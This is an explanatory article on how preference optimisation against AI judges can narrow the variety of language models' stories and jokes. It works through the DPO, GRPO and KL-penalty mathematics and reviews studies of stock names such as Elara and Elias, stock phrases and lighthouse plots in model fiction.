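# How training against AI judges affects the variety of language models' prose, stories and jokes

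## How AI judges enter training, and what counts as homogenisation

A large language model writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Laboratories train it first on an enormous body of text, then on narrower material that turns it into an assistant. The later stages require a way to decide which of the model's answers are good. A second program can check a sum or a piece of software, but no program can check a short story or a joke in the same way. Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model, called an AI judge. They use its scores or rankings of outputs to evaluate or train a model.

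People who read a lot of AI-written text complain that it all sounds alike. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, records the nicknames "AI slop" and "ChatGPTese" and attributes the sameness to training on preferences. AI judges are an obvious possible cause, since a single judge can grade every story in a training run, but they are only one of several ways that one model's habits can reach another.

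### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives an unusually full public account of a current training pipeline. It names the model that wrote, ranked or scored the material at almost every step.

During pretraining, which comes first, the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, scientific papers and code, and nobody scores its answers. The training text still includes other models' prose, partly because Ai2 added it. Late in pretraining, Ai2 mixed in example instructions and model-written reasoning, which raised the average on its benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7. To teach Olmo 3 to handle long documents, Ai2 also had an older assistant, OLMo 2 Instruct, write quizzes, debates, film scenes and dinner-party conversations about scientific papers, and inserted them into the papers. Papers with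 these insertions made up about 12% of the training text in the long-document stage. Researchers call the model at the end of pretraining a base model and often use it as the baseline in studies of what assistant training does, but Olmo 3's base model has already been trained on some assistant prose.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers, which another model can write. Ai2 took many of its chat prompts for Olmo 3 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For the reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers to the chat prompts. For Instruct, the version that answers directly, Ai2 replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Ai2 then filtered out answers that mentioned other developers or repeated themselves excessively, but this kind of filter doesn't remove the other model's writing style.

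The next stage is preference optimisation. The model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones. Ai2 built many pairs without a judge, taking the chosen answer from a large model (Alibaba's Qwen3 32B) and the rejected one from a tiny model in the same family. For other pairs, a GPT judge scored answers from a pool of models, and Ai2 used the worst as the rejected answer so that the two would differ clearly in quality.

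The GPT-judged pairs were biased towards longer answers. In a fifth of them, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ai2 found that models learn this bias from the pairs, and it capped the difference at 100 tokens for chat. The pairs built without a judge had a slightly stronger bias (564 tokens), because large models write longer answers than small ones. So a model that becomes wordy after preference optimisation has not necessarily learned this from a judge.

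The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. Mathematics, code and precise instructions earn verifiable rewards, meaning that a program checks the answer. For open-ended chat, Ai2 used Qwen3 32B as a judge that scored each answer between 0 and 1 during training. Chat supplied about 20% of the reinforcement-learning prompts for the reasoning model and 29% for Instruct. The same Qwen model had written many of the chosen answers in the previous stage, so its habits influenced Instruct twice, first through those answers and then through its scores.

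Developers also use models to filter training data and to help choose which version of a model to release. Ai2 used GPT-5 to select which web-search questions to keep in Olmo 3's training set. When Ai2 chose among finished checkpoints (saved copies of the model at different points in training), its test suite included AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers, although staff also read outputs in what they call "vibe tests". Choosing a checkpoint this way doesn't change any weights, but it does determine which version of the model the public gets.

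### From human raters to AI judges

AI feedback began as a substitute for human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a reward model learns from their comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. *Constitutional AI*, published in 2022 by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, used a model with a written list of principles to make the comparisons about harmlessness. Lee and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with RLHF in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a language model now either labels the pairs from which a reward model learns or directly provides the rewards during another model's training.

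*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the separate reward model for tasks that are hard to verify and having the model in training judge its own answers. The model grades them using rubrics (written lists of criteria), and DeepSeek trains its judging and answering together, with what it calls a minimal set of human annotations. More than ten specialist models then teach a single student model. The student generates text, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the teachers, which is another way for one model's habits to pass to another.

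Reports from two laboratories cannot establish how common this is, especially at companies that keep their models closed. They do fit a broader statement by Liu, Yu and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) states that learning from human or AI feedback remains the main method where nobody can check quality directly. Rubrics are also spreading in research. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recent work that turns them into rewards for long-form writing and medical questions.

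### From a verdict to a changed model

Suppose the prompt is "Write the opening line of a short story about a clock." The model in training, which researchers call the policy and treat as a probability distribution over possible answers, has produced two candidates:

- *The clock in her father's workshop had stopped on the night he died, and Ines came home to find out why.*
- *The town council voted, five to four, to abolish Tuesdays, and the clockmaker sent in his bill.*

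An AI judge picks the line about Ines. (The lines and the judge's taste are both invented.) The common way to train on such a verdict is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works on the pair itself and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, does without the reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. Training lowers the following quantity:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

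*x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen line and *y_r* the rejected one. π is the probability the policy gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The larger β is, the smaller the shift in probability the formula calls for. At the start, the policy and its copy agree, so both logarithms are zero and σ returns one half. The quantity then falls if the Ines line becomes more likely or the council line less likely. The formula has no term for how much better the judge found the Ines line, or why.

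Training on one preference pair barely changes a model, but Ai2 used pairs for about 260,000 prompts to train Olmo 3 Instruct. Because the same weights produce every sentence, each update also changes the probability of sentences similar to the chosen one. If a judge chose at random between stories about bereaved heirs and stories about town councils, the updates would roughly cancel out, but the effects of a slight, consistent preference for heirs would accumulate.

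Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reinforcement learning in *Olmo 3*, doesn't need pairs. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the judge scores each, and training makes answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the policy writes three lines about heirs and the council line, and the judge gives them 8, 7, 7 and 4. The mean is 6.5, so the advantages (each score minus the mean) are +1.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −2.5. Training then makes all three heir lines more likely and the council line much less likely. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and scores from 0 to 9. They averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability it gave each, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5.

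Only score differences within the group affect training. If every answer gets the same score, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing, which is why Ai2 discards such groups. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) applies the same logic to 1,000-word short stories, using a cheap grader in place of an expert one. The instructions for writing the cheap grader's rubric are to match the expert grader on advantage rather than absolute score.

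Many versions of GRPO, including the one Liu and colleagues used, divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a judge's weak preference can affect training as much as a strong one. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.5 and the council line's advantage becomes −1.67. If the judge instead gave the heirs lines 7.1 each and the council line 6.8, the preference would be about a tenth as strong, but the council line's advantage would be −1.73. Ai2 dropped the division because it inflates the advantages on prompts where the rewards hardly differ. Both teams left out the KL penalty, a term that penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model. Without it, the objective doesn't penalise the loss of the earlier model's range.

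The score may come from a rubric. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a model writes criteria for each prompt, a judge answers yes, part or no to each, and the weighted total is the reward. The instructions warn against criteria that an answer could satisfy with templates, keywords or length. The scoring prompt in *Writer-R1* (2026), a system for open-ended writing, describes the judge as "a rigorous academic reviewer" who goes through the rubric item by item. Such wording can also introduce taste. A criterion like "the first sentence establishes an emotional stake" would lead almost any judge to favour Ines over the council.

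### What counts as homogenisation

In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) places model outputs on a spectrum from homogeneous to heterogeneous and argues that which end is better depends on the task. A model should give the same answer whenever it is asked for the capital of France, but its stories should vary. Dhingra uses "homogenisation" to mean convergence on predictable or repetitive outputs in tasks that, like storytelling, call for variety.

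Convergence can happen within one model or across several. Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers to a repeated prompt differ. Cross-model similarity is how alike different models' answers are. Models can have low diversity without being similar to each other, for example if one always writes about heirs and another always writes about councils. Two models might also each use the same thirty plots. Each would then pass a test of its own diversity, but a reader who switched between them would gain no variety.

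The other axis is what repeats: the wording, the structure (the plot of a story, the layout of an essay) or the meaning. Suppose a model gets the clock prompt four times and returns these:

- *The clock in her father's workshop had stopped on the night he died, and Ines came home to find out why.*
- *Three weeks after the funeral, Tomas unlocked his grandmother's shop and heard something ticking behind the wall.*
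- *Nobody had wound the hall clock since Mother's burial, yet when Ruth opened the front door it was striking nine.*
- *My uncle left me a watch that ran backwards and a house I had sworn never to enter again.*

No two of them share even a pair of consecutive words, but they all tell the same story, in which a relative dies, an heir comes to the house or shop, and a timepiece goes wrong. Dhingra describes this pattern in the research on machine-written fiction, where stories differ in vocabulary but repeat plot elements. Whether a study finds homogenisation therefore depends a good deal on what it measures.

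| Measure | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unique word sequences | The share of all runs of *n* consecutive words in a sample that are different from one another | A plot retold in fresh words counts as new |
| Embedding similarity | The cosine between numerical representations of two texts, as a proxy for closeness in meaning | One number blends topic, tone and plot, and cannot show which of them repeats |
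| Vendi score | An estimate of how many effectively different outputs a sample contains | Whatever the underlying measure of similarity overlooks |
| Exact match | How often two answers are identical | Any repetition with a word changed |

Exact match suits short answers such as a character's name or a one-line joke. It detects no repetition in the four openings, which also get a perfect score for unique two-word sequences.

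The Vendi score starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of texts, with 1 for a text compared with itself. Dividing the table by the number of texts gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). Four identical texts score 1 and four wholly dissimilar ones score 4. The clock openings score 4 if similarity means shared pairs of words, but 1.8 if it means likeness of plot and a reader rates every pair at 0.8. Two Vendi scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure of similarity.

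All of these measures can indicate whether outputs have narrowed, but a low score is no evidence that an AI judge was responsible. *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that the loss of variety shows only across many outputs, and that models with no preference training of their own can pick up ChatGPT's narrowness from the ChatGPT text in their training data. A model fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's stories might produce four stories about bereaved heirs even if no judge had scored its outputs. To attribute that repetition to the judge, an experimenter would have to keep the base model, the example answers and the prompts fixed, and change only the source of the reward.

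## Why optimising one score narrows a model's output

Even if training against a judge worked perfectly, with unlimited computing power and no errors, the resulting model's output could still have very little variety. Several papers since 2024 derive what such a model would write from the judge's scores, what the model tended to write before this stage, and the weight of the KL penalty.

### The formula for the best policy

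Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first term is the average score *r* of what the policy writes. The KL divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as they move apart, and β sets the price of moving. (The prompt stays fixed, so these formulas leave it out.) One distribution achieves the maximum:

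$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the terms turns the objective into −β KL(π‖π\*) + β log *Z*. *Z* does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best choice of π is π\*.

DPO has the same target. Solving the formula for the score gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. The difference between the scores of a chosen and a rejected answer is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss.

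To compare two outputs *a* and *b*, divide one probability by the other. *Z* cancels, leaving

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of the two earlier opening lines about clocks, and the judge gives the line about Ines 0.8 and the line about the town council 0.7. At β = 1, the trained model picks the Ines line 52.5% of the time, a preference few readers would notice. At β = 0.1 it picks that line 73% of the time, and at β = 0.01 the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. At that setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the preferred output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

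Only the ratio of the score gap to β matters. Scoring out of 10 instead of out of 1 therefore has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores.

### Why common settings produce a single peak

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and mode collapse is when a model that could give many good answers keeps giving one or a few. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is often the result of optimising the training objective successfully, because when β is small and scores differ even slightly, π\* has nearly all its probability in one place.

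When outputs differ both in score and in how likely they were before training, β determines which one the trained model favours. In one of the paper's simulations, an output scoring 0.75 started out about 6.7 times as likely as an output scoring 1.0. The odds formula predicts that training makes the two equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. Consistent with this, the trained policy favoured the initially likelier output at β = 0.15 and the higher-scoring one at β = 0.10. The β that equalises two outputs depends on the pair, so in general no single β can make a large collection of good stories equally likely.

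In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues report that, under common settings, penalties based on either the divergence in the objective or the same divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(π_ref‖π), tend to concentrate the target on a single high-scoring region. This happens even though the two give different formulas for the optimum and textbooks call the first "mode-seeking" and the second "mass-covering".

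*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper about models that grade steps of reasoning, uses the same formula to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every output the reference model could produce keeps a probability above zero. But that probability could be 10⁻⁴³, and no reader will ever see an output that rare. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the sameness that people complain about in the output they get.

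If a judge gives two outputs the same score, the exponential is 1 and their relative odds stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A model that wrote nine stories about heirs for every one about a council would keep that ratio if the judge scored both kinds equally. Some of the narrowness of a judge-trained model may therefore have been present before that training.

### When a small majority takes everything

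Training on human feedback has the same problem. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine that 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% another. The standard reward model treats the difference between two answers' scores as the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first, so a reward model that captured this split perfectly would score the majority's answer only 0.04 higher. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained policy reproduces the 51–49 split at β = 1. The split becomes 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01. With no penalty (β = 0), the policy that earns the highest reward always gives the majority's answer.

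Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases in which training virtually erases a minority preference. This can happen even with a perfect reward model, because the reference model's imbalance multiplies the raters' imbalance. If raters favour one answer by about 51 to 49 and the reference model favours it by 99 to 1, then even at β = 1 the trained model favours it by about 103 to 1.

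To see how unevenly reference models divide probability between answers, researchers generated two answers to each prompt in tests with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models. The reference model often gave one answer almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer text is usually far less likely than a shorter one.

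This makes the experiment weaker evidence about fiction than it first appears. Any particular 500-word story has a tiny probability, but a reader is affected by how often a kind of plot turns up, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that use it.

The arithmetic also suggests why one AI judge might narrow a model more than a panel of people would. Suppose the panel's verdicts on heirs against councils split 51–49. The DPO loss is then lowest when σ is 0.51, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.04. If a judge picks the heirs every time, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. The difference comes from removing disagreement, so one human rater with firm tastes would have the same effect, and an AI judge whose verdicts on a pair often changed would be less of a problem.

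### What a taste for the familiar adds

So far the scores have had no connection with how probable a text is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a prompting method for recovering variety, consider raters who favour familiar text even when its quality is no better. They call this typicality bias and write the score as

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

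The first term is the real quality of the answer. The second uses the answer's probability under the reference model as a stand-in for familiarity, and α measures how much the rater cares about it. (Their version includes a noise term that cancels.) In the formula for the optimum, the familiarity term becomes $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, which is simply π_ref(y) to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the π_ref(y) already there gives

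$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model knows three equally funny jokes about coffee and tells them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training against an unbiased judge would leave these probabilities unchanged. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3. The cubes of the probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. With a power of 10, the probability of the most familiar joke rises above 0.99.

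Measuring preferences more accurately wouldn't help, because the bias is part of what the raters prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, and that the effect persists as the amount of preference data grows. Its own experiments concern imitation and found no comparable built-in tendency. Depending on the model and the data, supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less varied or more varied than the examples it should match.

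*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computes each answer's probability under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. It then fits a model that uses the difference in average log-probability per token to predict which answer in a pair was rated more helpful.

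The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the mean difference to one above it raised the familiar answer's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness instead of matching on it lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

These ratings came from people, so human judges favour familiar text too. A rougher comparison in the same paper also supports this. Five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 58–60% of pairs from a set labelled by GPT-4, and in 56–61% of pairs from a human-rated successor to HelpSteer. That comparison doesn't control for quality, and a base model may well assign more probability to an answer because it is better written.

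This objection also applies, less strongly, to the estimates of α. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or grammar, and people might reasonably find the more fluent one more helpful. HelpSteer also consists of assistant answers, and readers have less reason to want surprise in those than in a story or a joke.

The derivation also uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas the estimates use the average per token. For a 100-token answer, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. The power would then be about 1.06 at β = 0.1, which would hardly sharpen the distribution, and 6.7 at β = 0.001. The data support a positive α, but the estimates can't be put straight into the formula.

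### Two models and one judge

We can use the same formula to work out when a shared judge makes different models alike. Suppose Model A's jokes are 50% puns, 30% anecdotes and 20% absurd jokes, and Model B's are 20%, 30% and 50%. The judge scores every pun 1, every anecdote 0.5 and every absurd joke 0. Because all jokes of a type get the same score, we can apply the formula directly to the shares.

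Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' shares of each type. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the models have no type in common. It starts at 0.30.

| Training | Model A (puns, anecdotes, absurd) | Model B (puns, anecdotes, absurd) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Same judge, β = 1 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.33 | 0.31 |
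| Same judge, β = 0.25 | 0.92, 0.07, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Judges with opposite tastes, β = 0.25 | 0.92, 0.07, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.92 | 0.91 |

At β = 1 both models tell more puns, but the distance between them is no smaller than before. It drops to 0.12 at β = 0.25 and would be below 0.01 at β = 0.1. A shared judge therefore makes models more alike only under strong optimisation. If Model B's judge instead prefers absurd jokes to puns, optimisation of the same strength makes the models less alike, although each model's output becomes just as narrow as Model A's does under the shared judge.

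The odds of a pun show why weak optimisation fails to bring the two models together. Model A starts with 2.5 puns for every absurd joke and Model B with 0.4, so A's odds are 6.25 times B's. A shared judge multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 6.25 at every β. The models converge only because both approach 100% puns, which leaves little difference between their percentages.

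Convergence also requires a judge with a clear favourite. If the judge scored puns and anecdotes equally at 1, even a tiny β would eliminate only the absurd jokes. Puns would then make up 62.5% of Model A's jokes and 40% of Model B's, a distance of 0.225. Two laboratories with separate judges would get the same convergence as with a shared judge if both judges preferred puns, so finding that models sound alike wouldn't show that they had the same judge.

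### How closely real training follows the formula

Real training normally stops before it reaches the optimum. In an idealised version of training, each step multiplies an output's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds after *t* steps then match the formula with β = 1/(η*t*), so stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues infer from public statements that OpenAI used early stopping. They point out that it can reduce the bias but not remove it, because training is still moving towards a biased target.

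Without a KL penalty, as in *Olmo 3*, β in the idealised calculation keeps shrinking for as long as training continues. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards narrower output to the goal of maximising the average score. A KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it. The paper proposes removing it by dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability.

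The formula also assumes fixed scores, but GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so the gap between two kinds of answer depends on how many of each the group contains. If all stories about heirs get one score and all stories about councils get another, the gap after division is always 2 in a group with four of each. In a group with seven of one kind and one of the other, it is about 3. The push against the rarer kind therefore gets stronger as that kind disappears, at least until it stops appearing in the groups.

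GX-Chen and colleagues tested their theory on language models, and the results departed from it in both directions. In the simplest test, they asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to choose randomly between 1 and 2 and rewarded both answers equally. According to the formula, the two answers should keep their original odds. Instead, all but one of the ordinary runs, over a range of β values, ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. This is probably because an answer that comes up more often in training also collects more rewards, so its lead tends to grow.

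Their test on open-ended chat showed much less narrowing, and in this run the model didn't come close to repeating a single answer. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts, with a reward model scoring its answers. Training raised the average reward from 10.9 to 14.8, while semantic diversity fell only from 0.220 to 0.193. The average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error, and the variety of word sequences increased.

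Leaving out the KL penalty isn't enough to cause a collapse either. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured versions of Olmo 3 that Ai2 had trained without the penalty, using reinforcement learning directly from the base model. On average, these models kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity over 15 tasks. But their rewards gave no signal about creative writing. On those tasks, the models kept almost all of their variety and wrote stories that were no better than the base model's. So we can't infer from this result how much variety a model would lose if it were trained against a judge of fiction.

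Some released models have odds as extreme as the formula allows. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even spread over several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts the gap in log-odds exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. In the formula, a score difference of 0.014 at β = 0.001 would produce a gap of 14. However, the paper traces the collapse to post-training for following instructions, which need not involve a judge.

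Finally, the formula covers every possible output, but training can reward only what the model writes. If a model produces a story about a town council once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight answers has less than a 1% chance of containing one. High scores for such stories would then have little effect, even where the formula gives them most of the probability. Karouzos and colleagues cite a related 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that, on reasoning tasks, base models outperform models trained with verifiable rewards if both get many attempts.

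## Stock phrases, names and plots in the fiction of released models

The calculations so far describe the model that training aims for. Anyone with an account can also study a released model by collecting its stories and counting what repeats. Research groups that did this in 2025 and 2026 found stock phrases, a small set of characters and plots that recur across stories.

Outside researchers compare released models, and they cannot remove one stage of a model's training while keeping the rest. Their comparisons therefore cannot show that an AI judge caused the repetition, however strong it is. Finding out when in training a model lost variety requires earlier versions of that model. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) takes this approach, comparing human, base-model and post-trained continuations of the same opening.

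### One prompt, a hundred continuations

In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station in an unfamiliar town asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the story without its ending and had it write 100 continuations. Here is what the policeman says in four of them, slightly cut:

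- "Follow this street for two blocks, then take a left at the bakery"
- "Keep going straight for two blocks, then take a left"
- "Take the second left and cross the square"
- "Go straight ahead and take your second left, pass the old library"

In 50 of the 100 continuations, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18, the second right. A bakery is a landmark in 16. The policeman sometimes walks the man to the station, but he never behaves like Kafka's policeman.

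Each of these endings would seem reasonable on its own, since policemen do give directions. Kafka is also a harsh standard, and nobody asked 100 people to finish the story for comparison. Most of them might also have had the policeman direct the man to the station, but probably fewer than half would have had him say to take the second left.

### Over-used words and phrases

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, counted repeated words and phrases. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit, then divided the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human text. For single words, they took the human frequencies from wordfreq, a general list of word frequencies. For phrases, they used a mixture of Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books, most of which are old enough to be out of copyright. They dropped very common words before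 counting, so "heart hammered ribs" covers sentences such as "her heart hammered against her ribs".

Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, used "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often as the human writers did, and "voice trembling slightly" 731 times as often. It used the word "shimmered" at 2,882 times the human rate and the name "Elara" at 85,513 times. Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B overused some words and phrases to a similar degree.

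Ratios this large partly reflect how rare the pattern is in the comparison text. Human writers hardly ever name a character Elara, so a few more or fewer human uses would change that ratio severalfold. A general word list also covers a lot of nonfiction, where words like "stammer" and "shimmer" are rare, so any fiction would show part of the excess for such words.

A high ratio also doesn't mean that readers see the pattern often. Paech and colleagues found that some models used the construction "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as human writers. That ratio is far below the 1,192 for a hammering heart, but people use the construction fairly often themselves, so its overuse may be much more noticeable.

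Models in the same family overuse similar phrases, but these phrases differ between families, so two models can both use many stock phrases without sharing them.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) examined the first four words of every sentence in stories by 20 models, with names masked. The most common story opening made up 2.7% to 4.4% of all openings in the median model and 22% in the most repetitive case. The first author reviewed 80 frequent sentence openers in English and Spanish and classed 60 as clichés, 16 as uncertain and 4 as legitimate conventions such as "once upon a time".

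The researchers also report that the most frequent Spanish opener for sentences later in a story appeared in all 20 models' output. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model wrote several hundred Spanish stories, and an ordinary phrase would probably appear at least once in that much text by any writer. There is no count from human fiction for comparison.

Developers can also change wording quickly. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) note in *StoryScope* that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em-dashes than earlier versions. They also cite work by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which fine-tuning on human style cut the detection rate for AI-written creative prose from 97% to 3%. A list of telltale phrases therefore describes only the models of a particular period, and a model that no longer uses those phrases may still tell the same stories.

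### Elias, Mara and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models five minimal prompts, all variants of "Write a story" or "Tell me a story". Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times. One of Gemini's stories has a lighthouse keeper called Elias and begins, "The lighthouse at the edge of the world did not guide ships".

A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the 20,000 stories and the word "keeper" in 48.1%. The name Elias appears in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. At least one of 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories: these three names, "lighthouse" and seven occupations, including clockmaker, baker and librarian. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

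Hamilton and Mimno took their human fiction from 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and 272,600 amateur stories from Reddit. Only 235 of the Reddit stories, fewer than one in a thousand, mention a lighthouse, and three use the name Elara. The table gives uses per million words for each model and for the novels.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 7B (reasoning) | Novels |
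|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 | 7.2 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

The paper's abstract reports that the models differ little in their use of the 11 words. This is true of "lighthouse", which all four models use at least 240 times as often as the novelists do, but not of the names. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's fiction, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's, while Claude seldom uses any of the three.

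This comparison sets 1,000 answers by one model to one request against the work of many people who each had something different to write about. A novelist asked to "Write a story" a thousand times, with no memory of the earlier answers, might well keep returning to a lighthouse too. The comparison is therefore an unfair test of what the model can do, but it seems a roughly accurate description of what readers get, because a single model does answer that request for all of them.

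The bare prompts are a more serious limitation, since few people who want a story use a three-word prompt. Hamilton and Mimno say that more complex prompts and larger models behaved similarly, but they give no figures. The name study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues helps address this limitation because its prompts were more demanding. Every story had to include five items in a fixed order, and the model received the items as pictures or as a list.

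Names were still highly concentrated. In runs of about 200 stories per model with no special instructions about names, the average model gave its favourite name to 20.9% of its named characters and its five favourites to 45.5%. Two named characters drawn at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time. (These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which named anyone in only 12% of its stories and otherwise wrote about "the detective" and the like.)

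When the researchers removed the five items from the prompt for 15 of the models, the rate of near-duplicate stories rose from 38% to 71%. Results from "Write a story" therefore overstate how repetitive a model is for someone who supplies their own ideas, although 38% is still high.

Most work on repetitive fiction is on English, but this study also covers Spanish, French and German. The most common names differed considerably between languages, though Elara, Elias and Leo ranked among the top five in all four. In English, Elara accounted for 18.0% of named characters and Tiber for 12.3%. Only Gemma 3 produced Tiber, and the sample includes three versions of that model, so these pooled shares depend heavily on which models the researchers included.

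Mozo Quesada and colleagues used civil registers as a human baseline. Leo was the most popular name in both the French stories and the French register, but it was given to 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of the babies. Novelists don't choose names the way parents do, and the registers don't measure how often novelists reuse a name. Even so, it seems very unlikely that one character in six is called Leo in any country's literature.

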